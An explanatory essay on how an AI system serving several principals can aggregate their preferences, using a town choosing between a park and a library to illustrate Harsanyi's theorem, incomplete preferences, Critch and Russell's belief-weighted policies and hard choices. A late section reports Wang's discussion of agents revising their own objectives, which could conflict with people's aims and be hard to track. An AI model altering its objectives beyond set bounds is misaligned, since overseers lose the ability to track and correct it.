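The Nash product is attractive when the disagreement point is a real outcome that the principals consider fair, such as keeping their existing budgets. When it isn't, any unfairness in the disagreement point carries over into the result. The rule also gives a lot of power to anyone who is happy with the disagreement point. Dan prefers no change to every project, so if the town would otherwise do nothing, no project would leave everyone better off and the rule can select only N.

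### Facts, fairness or convention?

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord distinguish three things a designer might mean by putting people on a common scale. The first is that their utilities really compare that way. The second is that fairness requires treating them as if they did, perhaps to stop a person with extremely strong preferences from dominating everyone else. The third is that there is no fact about how they compare, but a common scale helps people reach an equitable agreement.

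Economists have long doubted the first claim. Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that comparisons between people were purely normative, with no scientific content, and Arrow thought they had no meaning at all. Pivato replies in a 2010 paper that people make similar comparisons all the time. Someone can remember being a teenager and judge that they enjoy playing the piano more now. To decide whether to get an education or try an addictive drug, they have to compare the lives of the rather different people they might become. He also thinks it is uncontroversial that someone who is healthy and safe is better off than someone in a concentration camp.

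This is a good argument for rough comparisons, but it does little to support precise ones. Nobody remembers having been both Ben and Chloe, and people disagree about whether welfare is happiness, satisfied preferences or something more objective, such as health and freedom. Pivato accepts that precise comparisons may be impossible between people in similar circumstances, who probably include most neighbours arguing about a park.

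In his 2009 paper, he describes two ways to understand the remaining gaps. Either there is a true comparison that we don't know, or there is none unless the difference is large. If λ has a true value, better evidence about Ben and Chloe could keep narrowing the bounds. If it doesn't, the bounds can narrow only so far, and the system would be wrong to report that L is "probably" better for the town.

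Designers can also claim different things under each of the three views. If they consider the comparison factual, they can say that L does more good than P+, but they need evidence that λ is above two thirds, and new evidence could prove them wrong. If they consider it a matter of fairness, they can say that the system gave everyone equal weight, but they have to defend that idea of equality. For example, equalising ranges within the town's choice would give Dan's worst option the same score however badly the building work affected him. If they consider the scale only a convention, they can say that the system followed an agreed procedure. That claim is more convincing if people agreed to the procedure before they knew whose favourite it would choose, because once they knew, Fay would want equal variances and Gus equal ranges.

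Some designers might prefer to say that their system makes no comparisons between principals. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) rejects a narrow version of the claim that social choice requires comparisons of welfare, but concludes that current theory supports a broader version. The Nash product, for example, picks P+ over L without comparing Ben's welfare with Chloe's. But P+ gives the higher total only if λ is less than two thirds, so anyone who cares about total welfare still has to ask whether it is.

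## What changes when outcomes are uncertain?

The total, the maximin rule and the Nash product combine the same scores in different ways, and a system choosing between projects with known outcomes doesn't have to use any particular one. That changes when the town's options include gambles, such as a grant application that might fail. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if the system judges gambles consistently and respects unanimity, it has to add up its principals' utilities.

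### Why consistent gambling leads to addition

Harsanyi's theorem covers lotteries whose probabilities everyone accepts. It assumes that every principal ranks lotteries by expected utility, and that the group's ranking does too. It also assumes Pareto indifference: if every principal is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. The group's utility function must then be

u₀(x) = θ₁u₁(x) + … + θₙuₙ(x) + γ,

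where θᵢ is the weight on principal i and γ is a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. Pareto indifference alone allows negative weights, so the group could count Ben's gains as losses. Pareto preference rules this out by requiring the group to consider one lottery at least as good as another whenever all the principals do.

A coin toss shows why the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Suppose one option gives Ben a utility of 1 and Chloe 0, another gives Ben 0 and Chloe 1, and a third gives each of them 0.5. A toss between the first two also gives each of them an expected 0.5, so Ben and Chloe are indifferent between the toss and the third option, and the group must be too. A group that follows expected utility values the toss at the average of its values for the first two options, so it must value the third option at that average. Repeating the argument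 with other odds and options rules out everything except weighted sums.

Maximin fails this test because it values the two unequal options at 0 and the equal one at 0.5. The Nash product also fails, because in the town it favoured a lottery between P+ and L over either project, which a group that follows expected utility never does. Supporters of these rules can reject the assumption that the group must follow expected utility, as Peter Diamond did in 1967. If only one of two people can have something, tossing a coin for it seems fairer than giving it to Ben, but a sum with equal weights treats the coin toss and giving it to Ben as equally good.

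Any positive weights satisfy Harsanyi's conditions, so his theorem doesn't determine the weights and can't settle whether the town should build P+ or L. Even "equal weights" has no meaning until someone has fixed the scales. Harsanyi went on to assume interpersonal comparisons and equal treatment to get an unweighted sum. A system that relies on his theorem still needs one of the methods from the last section to set the weights.

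### Which of Ana's utilities should count?

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't apply to Ana because it assumes complete preferences. Danan and colleagues extend it to principals with a multi-utility representation. Under Pareto preference, the group also has a set of utility functions, each of which is a weighted sum of one function from each principal's set. The weights are zero or positive, and both the weights and the functions chosen can differ from one group function to the next.

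With the scores from the last section and a weight of 1 for each resident, the sums depend on which function represents Ana:

| Function used for Ana | P+ | P | L | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 8 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| u₂ | 7 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Average of u₁ and u₂ | 7.5 | 4.5 | 8 | 0 |

A group that keeps the first two rows can't rank L against P+, as in the last section. But under the theorem it can also keep only the third row, which puts L first and ranks everything. This doesn't override any of Ana's preferences, since the average keeps them all. The group's ranking is more complete than hers only because the designers assumed that one function could stand for her. If they had picked u₁ instead, P+ would have come first, and Ana hasn't given them any reason to prefer either function.

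The group's ranking can also be less complete than its members' rankings. Ben and Chloe can each rank every lottery, but the group can keep several sets of weights, as in Sen's method for rough comparisons. This assumes that no single set of weights is justified.

A principal's weight can also depend on which utility function the group uses for her. The theorem allows a group to give Ana a weight of one quarter when it uses u₁ and three quarters when it uses u₂, so she counts for more when she leans towards the library. Danan and colleagues can prevent this with an independence condition that links the group's rankings for different sets of preferences. But the condition also makes the group use every function in each principal's set, so the group could no longer pick one for Ana. It is an open problem whether a weaker condition could keep the weights separate from the utilities and still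 allow a choice.

The theorem also requires the set of possible sums to be closed, meaning that it contains its own limits. This is always possible if a finite number of functions represents each principal, as two do for Ana. Otherwise, some of the group's functions may be limits of weighted sums without being weighted sums themselves.

Pareto indifference is too weak for people like Ana because it allows the group to subtract one of her functions from another. For example, u₁ − u₂ gives both parks 1, no change 0 and the library −2. If Ana were the only principal, a system could use these scores without violating the condition. It would then rank P+ equal to P and the library below no change, although she disagrees with both rankings.

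In *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019) also drop the continuity condition, which rules out one good being infinitely more important than another. In their example, someone values fame and love but can compare them only roughly. Two units of either are better than one of the other, but one unit of fame can't be ranked against one unit of love. Money matters only as a tiebreaker. No set of ordinary utility functions can represent such preferences, so McCarthy and colleagues represent them with lists or tables of numbers. They keep the independence axiom for mixtures of lotteries.

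McCarthy and colleagues add a condition for incomplete preferences. In its simplest form, if one person can't compare two options and everyone else is indifferent between them, the group can't compare them either. Together with the usual Pareto conditions, this implies that the group's ranking follows a sum of the principals' utilities, where each utility is a list or table rather than a single number. The condition excludes the third row of the table. If Ben and Chloe didn't care which project the town built, a group that used Ana's average would still rank P+ above L, by 2.5 to 2, although Ana, the only person with a stake, couldn't rank them. Designers who want the system to settle such pairs therefore have to give up a condition that McCarthy and colleagues find plausible.

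*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) replaces the Pareto condition with a companion condition. The resulting rules respect some forms of unanimity that Danan and colleagues' rules do not.

### When people agree for opposite reasons

All these results assume that everyone accepts the same probabilities. Suppose Ben and Chloe can bet on tomorrow's weather. If it rains, Ben gains 1 and Chloe loses 1. If it stays dry, the reverse happens. Ben thinks the chance of rain is 80%, so he expects to gain 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Chloe thinks it is 20%, so she also expects to gain 0.6. Both want the bet, so the Pareto rule ranks it above not betting. But if their units are comparable, the bet only moves welfare from one of them to the other.

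Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two gentlemen considering a duel. Each values winning at 1, losing at −5 and not fighting at 0. If each is 85% sure that he will win, each expects 0.1 from the duel, so both prefer to fight, even though their total utility will be −4 whoever wins.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this kind of agreement spurious. He describes a poor country where everyone wants a bridge to its rich neighbour. Some people expect the bridge to end the old way of life and welcome that, while the others cherish that way of life and expect the bridge to leave it alone. Mongin argues that a preference isn't in itself a reason for an outside observer to rank one option above another. The observer has to look at the reasons behind the preference, and here those reasons conflict.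 The agreement therefore doesn't settle whether the observer should support the bridge. Broome (1991), in *Weighing goods*, goes further and rejects the Pareto principle itself as an "ill-begotten hybrid" meant to link people's preferences with the general good.

Even the town's agreement about the bench could be spurious. Ben might want it because he likes having teenagers around and thinks it will attract them, while Chloe might want it because she thinks it will keep them away. The system would record the same choices if they agreed about everything, so to notice the difference it would have to ask what each of them expects to happen.

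Even a small disagreement can produce such cases. Suppose Ben puts the chance of rain at 30% and Chloe at 20%, so both expect a dry day. They can still find a bet that both like, using a wheel that they agree has a one-in-three chance of stopping on red. Ben wins if it rains, or if it stays dry and the wheel stops on red. He puts his chance of winning at 0.3 + 0.7/3, or about 53%, while Chloe puts it at 0.2 + 0.8/3, or about 47%. At even stakes, each expects to gain. In Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice, people assign their own probabilities to events. Mongin shows that in this theory, any two people with different beliefs have infinitely many such agreements if they rank at least one pair of outcomes in opposite orders.

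These agreements make it impossible to extend Harsanyi's theorem directly. To respect every agreement about gambles, the group has to value each gamble at a weighted sum of Ben's and Chloe's own expected utilities. Ben thinks the chance of rain is 80%, so the group must count a gain to him in the rain four times as much as the same gain in dry weather. If the group itself follows expected utility, it must also put the chance of rain at 80%. But it must put the chance at 20% by the same argument for Chloe. The group can't do both, so it has to give one of them a weight of zero and adopt the other's preferences. A stronger Pareto condition, which lets Chloe decide whenever Ben is indifferent, rules out giving either of them zero weight.

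A group whose members disagree about both facts and values can't follow expected utility, respect every agreement and give everyone some influence at the same time. Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish illustrated this conflict for two people in 1989, and Mongin proved a general version for Savage's theory in 1995.

### Respecting only agreements based on shared beliefs

Gilboa and colleagues keep expected utility for the group and weaken the Pareto condition. Their version applies only to gambles in which everyone agrees on the probability of every event involved, so it doesn't cover the bet on rain or the duel. They prove that this condition holds exactly when the group's utility is a weighted sum of the principals' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of the principals' probabilities. Ruling out negative weights requires further conditions.

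The result about beliefs is surprising because the condition doesn't require the group to respect any judgement on which people differ. The proof starts with an event that everyone thinks has a 50% chance. Each principal is indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't. The group must be indifferent too, so it must also put the chance at 50%. Because people can divide events as finely as they like, Gilboa and colleagues can then extend this to all probabilities.

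If the town gives Ben and Chloe equal weight in both sums, it puts the chance of rain at 50% and values their bet at zero. Any cost of arranging the bet would then be a reason against it. The two sets of weights can differ, though. The council could count every resident's welfare equally but give a meteorologist more weight on the weather. Gilboa and colleagues deny only that society can justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it, and they say they aren't arguing against the duel itself.

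Agreement about probabilities can be misleading too. Mongin describes an urn with a few white balls and many black ones. Suppose 10% are white. Ben and Chloe each draw a ball, look at it and put it back, and neither sees the other's. A council that has seen neither ball wants to know whether the number of white balls drawn was even, meaning zero or two. If Ben drew a white ball, he puts the chance at 10%, because the number is even only if Chloe drew one too. The same goes for Chloe. If both report 10%, both must have drawn white balls, so the number is certainly even. But averaging their answers still gives 10%.

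Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, describe this kind of problem, called "complementary ignorance", as an objection to the restricted Pareto condition. They point out that anyone who knows enough about people's beliefs to apply the condition could instead pool those people's private information. Ben and Chloe could do this themselves by hearing each other's answers. Each would then work out what the other had drawn, and the disagreement with the council would disappear. A system should therefore let its principals share what they know before it averages anything.

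Averaging also gives inconsistent results when new evidence arrives. Ben and Chloe put the chance of rain at 80% and 20%, for an average of 50%. They then see dark clouds, which are twice as likely before rain as before a dry day. Ben's estimate rises to about 89% and Chloe's to 33%, so their new average is 61%. But if the group applies the same evidence to its original 50%, it gets 67%, so its belief depends on whether it averages before or after taking the clouds into account. According to Pivato and Tchouante, Franz Dietrich solved this problem in 2021 by using a geometric average. In this example, that means multiplying Ben's and Chloe's odds and taking the square root, which gives a probability of 50% before the clouds and 67% after them.

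Pivato and Tchouante doubt that one theorem should determine both a group's values and its beliefs, because how to weigh people's welfare is an ethical question and the chance of rain is a question of evidence. They use a separate condition for each. For welfare, they rely on events whose probabilities people nearly agree on, even if their other beliefs differ widely. Ben and Chloe may disagree about tomorrow's temperature, for example, but probably not about the chance that its sixth decimal place will be a 7. If the group respects its members' agreements about gambles on such events, its welfare function must be a weighted sum, but its beliefs are left open.

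For beliefs, they consider only gambles between two outcomes that everyone ranks the same way. The group's estimate must then lie within the range of its members' estimates, which for Ben and Chloe is 20% to 80%. This condition still gives the wrong answer for the urn, where both estimates are 10%. But because the conditions are separate, designers can replace this one without changing how the system weighs welfare.

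### Letting predictions shift the weights

The other way out is to respect every agreement and let the group depart from expected utility. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, study an AI system that follows a policy its principals chose in advance. They call a policy Pareto-optimal if no other policy gives one principal a higher expected utility, by that principal's own beliefs, without giving another a lower one. The system must then choose each action to maximise

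w₁P₁(o)E₁ + … + wₙPₙ(o)Eₙ,

where wᵢ is principal i's starting weight, Pᵢ(o) is the probability that this principal gave to what the system has observed, and Eᵢ is the utility that this principal would now expect from the action.

Principals whose predictions come true therefore gain influence. If Ben and Chloe start with equal weights, their weights become proportional to 0.8 and 0.2 if it rains, and to 0.2 and 0.8 if it stays dry. This happens because a policy can specify a different action for each kind of weather. Ben thinks rain is likely, so he cares mostly about what the policy does in the rain, while Chloe cares mostly about what it does if the day is dry. Both gain if each gets more say in the case they expect.

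Suppose the council ties the choice of project to tomorrow's weather, which has no effect on how good a park or a library would be. Using the scores from the last section, the residents expect the following:

| Policy | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|
| Always P+ | 3 | 2 |
| Always L | 1 | 5 |
| Toss a fair coin | 2 | 3.5 |
| P+ if it rains, L if it's dry | 2.6 | 4.4 |

Ben and Chloe both prefer the weather policy to the coin toss. With the shifted weights, P+ beats L by 2.8 to 1.8 after rain, and L beats P+ by 4.2 to 2.2 after a dry day. A system with fixed weights would choose the same project in either case, unless the projects were tied. If Ben and Chloe had the same beliefs, the observations would never shift their weights, and the formula would reduce to Harsanyi's.

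However, the extra utility they expect comes from the same kind of spurious agreement as the bet on rain. In Critch and Russell's own example, a robot has to divide a cake between two people who each value a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. One is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and the other is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever was right, each expects 27, compared with 20 from sharing it. But their combined utility is then 30 whatever the cake's colour, compared with 40 from sharing. Someone like Mongin wouldn't consider both people's support for this policy a good reason to adopt it.

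Critch and Russell instead ask what would persuade people to share a system in the first place. Their example is two nations that might build a powerful AI system together or race to build separate ones. Each nation would judge a shared system by its own beliefs, so both may find a policy easier to accept if it lets them bet on those beliefs. If the alternative is a race that leaves both less time for safety, losing some welfare to a bet could be worth it. But this argument supports the policy only as a bargain, so the designers couldn't also claim that it does the most good.

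The bargain may not last, because after the rain Chloe would have an obvious reason to demand her old weight back. Critch and Russell assume that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree, and that they honour the deal once the weather has settled the bet. They leave for later work the case where principals keep some control over the system, although they acknowledge that people usually continue to exist in the system's environment.

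The shifts can also become extreme. If Ben and Chloe each repeat their forecasts for three days, treat each day as independent, and it rains every time, Ben ends up with 98.5% of the weight. Someone who assigned zero probability to an event that then happened would permanently lose all influence. Chloe's interest in the library doesn't become less important because she is bad at predicting rain. If the town cares about her welfare, it could set a minimum for her weight, but it would then have to give up some policies that both residents would have preferred beforehand.

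Critch and Russell also give each principal a single utility function and a single set of probabilities, so their result doesn't cover Ana. Danan and colleagues' theorem covers her, but only if she and her neighbours agree on the probabilities. Some of Pivato and Tchouante's results allow a person to hold several probability estimates, as in Truman Bewley's model. The group's estimates must then lie within the range of its members' estimates, but that range may be so wide that the group can't rank many gambles.

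## How should the system choose among the options left open?

The Pareto rule and rough comparisons between the residents both leave P+ and L unranked, but the town can pay for only one of these projects. Its system needs a further rule for choosing between unranked projects, and that rule can decide which residents get the project they prefer.

### Which options belong on the list?

Decision theorists call an option maximal, or undominated, if no available option beats it. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter standard, admissibility, which requires an option to be best according to at least one of the utility functions the chooser allows.

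A compromise can be maximal without being best under any allowed utility function. Suppose Ana has two utility functions and allows any weighted average of them. A playground scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, a reading room scores 0 and 1, and a garden with a bookshelf scores 0.4 on both. The garden is maximal because the playground is worse on the second function and the reading room is worse on the first. But if w is the weight on the first function, the playground is worth w and the reading room is worth 1 − w. One of them is always worth at least 0.5, while the garden is always worth 0.4, so the garden is never best. A coin toss between the other two also beats the garden, with an expected score of 0.5 on both functions.

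Whether the system should drop the garden depends on whose functions these are. If both are Ana's, she would rank something else above the garden however she weighed play against reading. If one is Ben's and the other Chloe's, the garden is the only project that gives both of them something, and a coin toss would leave one of them with nothing. Levi's standard excludes the garden because no weighting of the two functions gives it the highest sum. Maximin would select it if the two scales were comparable.

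Admissibility also depends on more than the ranking. If the garden scored 0.6 on both functions, it would be best under their equal average but not under either function alone. Adding averages to the set never changes Ana's preferences, but here it would make the garden admissible. Designers who use Levi's standard therefore have to decide whether to include averages. For the town's actual shortlist, the two standards agree because P+ is best under u₁ and L is best under u₂.

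In a 1997 article on maximisation, Amartya Sen defended choosing a merely maximal option. In his view, a rational chooser must not pick an option when a better one is available, but doesn't have to find one that is at least as good as all the others, because there may not be one. If Buridan's ass can't compare its two bales of hay, neither is best, but eating either is maximal because the only option it can rank against them, starving, is worse. A system that waited for a best project would likewise leave the town with N.

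### Five ways to finish the choice

Sen's argument permits the town to build either project. The table shows five ways to settle on one.

| Rule | What it assumes | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Pick either | Nobody could reasonably complain about either result | Anyone favoured by the system's habits |
| Draw lots | Equal chances are a fair substitute for a shared outcome | Anyone with several versions of their project in the draw |
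| Keep the status quo | An existing plan has a claim that new ones lack | Whoever made the existing plan |
| Use a secondary criterion, such as cost | The criterion matters, but less than the residents' preferences | Whoever chooses the criterion |
| Ask the principals | Somebody can answer and has the authority to do so | Whoever gets the casting vote |

How a system picks matters more when it makes the same choice many times. If it serves 1,000 towns with this dispute and always takes the first project in alphabetical order, every town gets longer library hours, whereas drawing lots would give about half of them a park.

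The status quo rule comes from Truman Bewley, who supposed that people keep their current plan unless they prefer the alternative. All three residents prefer both projects to N, so the rule lets the council abandon N but doesn't determine whether it should choose P+ or L. It would do so only if the council had already adopted one of them. If last year's council had announced longer library hours, Chloe would win. That seems reasonable if the library has already hired staff, but less so if the announcement was a mistake in a press release.

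The system can safely apply a secondary criterion only to the shortlist. If P costs less than L, and L costs less than P+, using cost to settle each unranked pair creates the same cycle as letting Eve fill Ana's gaps. If the system removes P and N first, it chooses L because L costs less than P+.

Cost would then decide the choice even if L were only $100 cheaper. Ana's gap would remain even after much larger improvements, so the criterion treats it as if it were a tie. The council can accept this as a way to decide, but the system shouldn't record the result as Ana's preference.

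Some secondary criteria suit gaps with a particular cause. In *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, Hill (2016) proposes that a person's preferences are incomplete when their confidence in the relevant beliefs is too low for the stakes. One way to choose anyway is to use only the beliefs they hold with enough confidence. Evidence that is good enough for placing a bench might then be too weak for placing a hospital. This doesn't help Ana, whose gap comes from her values.

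Asking the residents doesn't settle the matter either. Ben and Chloe would each name a different favourite, so Ana would have the deciding vote, but she has no preference.

### When the options are gambles

Incomparable prizes cause a further problem when the choice is between gambles. Suppose the council offers Ana two gambles on the same toss of a fair coin:

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
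| S | P+ | L |
| T | L | P |

She can't compare P+ with L or L with P, so she has no preference between the two prizes however the coin lands. But S offers an even chance of P+ or L, and T offers an even chance of P or L. The only difference in the mix of prizes is the bench, which she wants.

Philosophers call this opaque sweetening, after a puzzle in Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010) about preferences that stay the same when one option is slightly improved. In Ryan Doody's retelling in *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, a coin toss has decided which of two closed boxes holds a ski holiday voucher and which holds a beach holiday voucher. One box also contains a small bonus.

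One argument for S is that it stochastically dominates T. For any prize, S gives Ana at least as good a chance as T of getting something at least as good, and it gives her a better chance of getting something at least as good as P+. S also ranks higher under the multi-utility formula, because its expected score is higher than T's by both u₁ (2 against 1.5) and u₂ (2.5 against 2).

The other argument is based on what will actually happen. Suppose a friend who shares Ana's preferences has seen how the coin landed. Whichever way it landed, the friend has no preference between the gambles. Ana knows this in advance, so it seems odd to require her to choose S only because she knows less than her friend. Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, defends a constraint of this kind and shows that the decision theories then available for such cases violate it. Bales, Cohen and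 Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, defend a similar criterion, which they call Competitiveness.

Ralf Bader argues for the first approach in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017). *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* also argues for it, and tries to rebut the argument from the better-informed friend. One reply to that argument is that the friend never compares P+ with P. The friend compares P+ with L on heads and L with P on tails, so neither comparison shows the advantage of the bench.

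A third gamble, T′, makes the case for S clearer. T′ gives P on heads and L on tails. S beats T′ because it gives a better prize on heads and the same one on tails. But T′ is just T with the prizes for heads and tails swapped. Anyone who says that Ana may choose T over S but not T′ over S has to explain why it should matter which side of a fair coin gives which prize.

S is also the better policy for many towns. If 1,000 towns took S and another 1,000 took T, each group would end up with about 500 parks and 500 libraries, but only the first group's parks would have benches. Defenders of T can reply that Ana is making one choice, and that no single toss will give her P+ in place of P. But a system that stores her preferences as a set of utility functions would have to stop using those functions to rank gambles if it accepted this reply. Doody proves in *Hard Choices Made Harder* that any decision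 theory for such cases must violate at least one of a handful of plausible constraints.

### A dominance argument against incomparability

Some philosophers think this drawback shows that the options were comparable after all. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, later retitled *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, derive a contradiction from two principles. One of them, Negative Dominance, states that one lottery can be better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. This is weaker than the principle behind the case for T. It allows S to be better than T, because P+ is better than P.

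Under the other principle, Personal Good, one lottery is better overall than another if it gives some people stochastically better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. It applies only where the choice doesn't affect anyone's chance of existing.

Their example involves two people and two careers, but two districts work just as well. Ivy has the same preferences as Ana but lives in another district. Each district will get its own project, and each woman cares only about the project in her district.

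| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First | P for Ana, L for Ivy | L for Ana, P for Ivy |
| Second | P+ for Ana, P for Ivy | L for both |

Both lotteries give Ivy an even chance of P or L. The first gives Ana the same chance, while the second gives her an even chance of P+ or L. By Personal Good, the second lottery is therefore better. But if P and L are incomparable for each woman, no outcome of the second lottery is better than any outcome of the first, so by Negative Dominance the second lottery isn't better. Either one of the principles is false or the park and the library are comparable.

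Tarsney and colleagues point out that cycles arise if one outcome counts as better than another whenever it gives one person something better and the other person something no worse. This rule would make the lotteries' outcomes comparable, because on heads the second lottery gives Ana something better than the first does and gives Ivy something no worse. But if each outcome is written as Ana's project followed by Ivy's, and L+ is slightly longer library hours, then (P+, P) would beat (P, L+), which would beat (L+, L), which would beat (L, P+), which would beat (P+, P).

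The argument also applies to gaps that come from disagreement. If Ben and Chloe replace Ana, and two people who share their preferences replace Ivy, then all four can rank every project, and none of them is worse off with the second lottery than with the first. The Pareto rule therefore favours the second lottery, although it doesn't rank any of that lottery's outcomes against any outcome of the first. A system that applies the Pareto rule to gambles violates Negative Dominance even if every principal's preferences are complete.

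Defenders of incomparability could give up Personal Good. Some egalitarians already reject it, because following it would mean giving up a guarantee that two people end up equally well off in order to give each a slightly better chance. Others may doubt that a chance is good for anyone apart from the result it leads to. But Tarsney and colleagues note that these objections are unrelated to incomparability.

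Tarsney and colleagues think it more natural to replace Negative Dominance with a weaker principle: on every acceptable completion, some outcome of the better lottery must be better than some outcome of the other, though these outcomes can differ between completions. If the park is at least as good as the library, (P+, P) is better than (P, L). If the library is better, (L, L) is better than (P, L). The second lottery therefore meets this requirement in both cases. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the weaker principle avoids the conflict whenever the lotteries have finitely many outcomes.

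They also show that the original principles can conflict when every outcome is ranked, if a lottery has infinitely many outcomes. In their example, each possible person has a two-thirds chance of a good life if they exist. Yet every outcome contains one more bad life than good lives, so total welfare is certain to be negative. Swapping the good and bad lives would worsen each person's chances but make the total certain to be positive. At least one of the principles therefore can't hold in every case.

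A system that already represents Ana's preferences with several utility functions can give up Negative Dominance with little loss. Giving it up is harder for people who say she may choose T, because their principle implies Negative Dominance. They would instead have to reject Personal Good or accept that all options are comparable.

### Handing hard choices to people

Even if the town's system can rank gambles, it still has to deal with P+ and L. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes that machines learn to recognise hard choices, meaning choices between options on a par, and involve people in them. In her view, a machine may flip a coin if the options are incomparable, if it is uncertain which is better, or if a vague concept leaves the matter indeterminate. But the fact that options are on a par never justifies a coin toss. People have to make that choice themselves, by committing to an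 option.

In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (February 2026), the interviewer objects that a system without this ability would go wrong only in hard cases. Chang compares such a system to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career and spouse. None of their choices need be bad, but the child would become the person they wanted and would lose the chance to decide who to be. In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) similarly argues that several definitions of fairness are on a par, so only people can commit to one, which developers can then build into a system.

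The proposal fits Ana better than it fits the town. She could commit to reading more, which would give her a reason to favour the library. Ben and Chloe don't face a hard choice, because each knows what they want. The council could commit the town to becoming a place for readers, but Ben would then lose his park because of a commitment he didn't make.

Ana's ranking also doesn't show whether her options are on a par or incomparable in Chang's sense, so the system can't use it to decide whether a coin toss is acceptable. It could ask Ana whether she would mind one.

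*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025; presented at FAccT 2026) argues that current AI agents can't detect hard choices. An agent that adds up weighted objectives always finds a winner or a tie. An agent that lists the undominated options can't identify hard choices either, because its list can include pairs that nobody finds hard to choose between. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake.

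As a remedy, Wang suggests a group of reward models with slightly different weights, which is another form of multi-utility representation. When the models give conflicting results, the agent flags the choice as hard. Wang presents this as an untested concept.

The results would depend on the range of weights the designers allow. In Ana's case, P+ beats L whenever u₁ gets more than a third of the weight. If they allowed u₁ only weights between 0.4 and 0.6, P+ would come out best in every model, and the system would never flag the choice she finds hardest.

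Wang doubts that ordinary people could give the right answers, because distinguishing incomparability from indifference or uncertainty takes conceptual training. Nielsen and Rigotti's gambling experiment suggests that he is too pessimistic about easy cases, where few participants mixed up "the same" and "don't know".

Time is a more serious obstacle. A driverless car might face many hard choices on one journey, and handing each one to the driver would be dangerous. People can sometimes make these choices in advance. Wang describes a simulation of liver transplants in the United States that compared hundreds of allocation policies by total deaths, regional differences in access and other outcomes. The researchers left the choice of policy to the people responsible for it. Once those people choose a policy, it ranks the patients for each organ automatically. The town could do the same by agreeing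 on a rule before it knows which projects will make the shortlist.

### Letting the system change its own objectives

Wang also considers whether an agent could resolve a hard choice itself, by deliberating until it forms a preference, as a person might by rethinking their priorities. A coin toss or a fixed default would select an option without forming a preference. To form one, the agent would have to revise its own objectives, and Wang knows of no technology that lets agents do this as people do. Some systems can adjust their reward functions, but only within limits and for purposes that their designers set.

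Wang gives a tentative reason to want agents that can resolve hard choices. In some cases there may be no time to ask anyone, and a random choice may seem inappropriate. Randomising also breaks the causal link between an agent's internal states and its choice, which partly releases the agent from accountability. If we wanted to hold agents accountable for hard choices, they would have to resolve those choices themselves. Wang calls this condition a "big 'if'", since most philosophers seem sceptical that AI agents can be accountable.

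Accountability doesn't require an agent that changes its own objectives, though. If the council tells the system to choose the cheaper of two unranked projects, the residents know whom to blame for the result. The council is also accountable if it chooses to draw lots.

Wang raises three concerns about such agents. Their new objectives might conflict with ours, objectives that keep changing are difficult to track, and some trade-offs should perhaps always be left to people. An agent could in principle revise its objectives only within set bounds, but he thinks those bounds might be hard to draw. He offers these points as a framework for weighing the gains and risks, and doesn't reach a conclusion.

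For a system with several principals, the revision would also outlast the choice that prompted it. Suppose the town's system chose L by giving more weight to reading. Unless someone reset the weights, the change would also favour the library in next year's budget. Such persistence is part of what makes a person's commitments valuable, but in the town it would put Ben at a disadvantage in every later decision because of a change that no resident had made.

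## Can the system act consistently over a series of choices?

A rule for choosing between P+ and L settles one decision at a time. Over several decisions, a system can make only permitted choices and still leave all its principals worse off. Broome's puzzle about Ana's successive choices also arises for a whole town. Suppose the town has planned P+, and the system first swaps P+ for L, then L for P. Each swap is between unranked projects, but all three residents have lost a bench and gained nothing.

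Philosophers call a set-up like this a money pump, because a contractor who arranged the swaps could keep the price of the bench. A money-pump argument tries to show that certain preferences, here incomplete ones, are irrational because they would expose someone to this kind of loss, even if that person knew about every offer in advance.

### Can a contractor force the loss?

The system doesn't have to make both swaps, since on Tuesday it could just as well keep L. If it looks ahead on Monday, it also has a reason to refuse the first swap, because giving up P+ might lead to P and can't lead to anything better than P+. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022) accepts that this kind of caution blocks the two-step pump. He then constructs a series of offers in which the same caution causes the loss.

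In the town's version, the contractor also offers P−, a smaller park without a bench, and L−, shorter library hours. Everyone prefers P to P− and L to L−, but in the town's ranking every park is incomparable with both library plans. The town starts with P+, and the system knows all the offers in advance. The series ends when the system accepts an offer.

| Offer | If the system accepts | If it refuses |
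|---|---|---|
| 1 | The town gets P | Offer 2 follows |
| 2 | The town gets P− | Offer 3 follows |
| 3 | The town gets L | Offer 4 follows |
| 4 | The town gets L− | The town keeps P+ |

The system works backwards from the last offer. It can't compare L− with P+, so it might accept or refuse offer 4. Refusing offer 3 could therefore lead to L−, which is worse than L, and can't lead to anything better than L. Being cautious, the system would accept offer 3. At offer 2, it is therefore choosing between P− and L, and might choose either. Refusing offer 1 could therefore lead to P−, which is worse than P, and won't lead to anything better than P. So the system accepts P at offer 1, although it could have kept P+ by refusing every offer.

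Besides the definition of a gap and the possibility of such a series, the argument relies on these main premises:

- A rational agent predicts its later choices and takes them into account.
- Knowingly paying for something you could have kept for free is irrational.
- If a gap survives a small worsening of one option, it also survives some worsening of the other.
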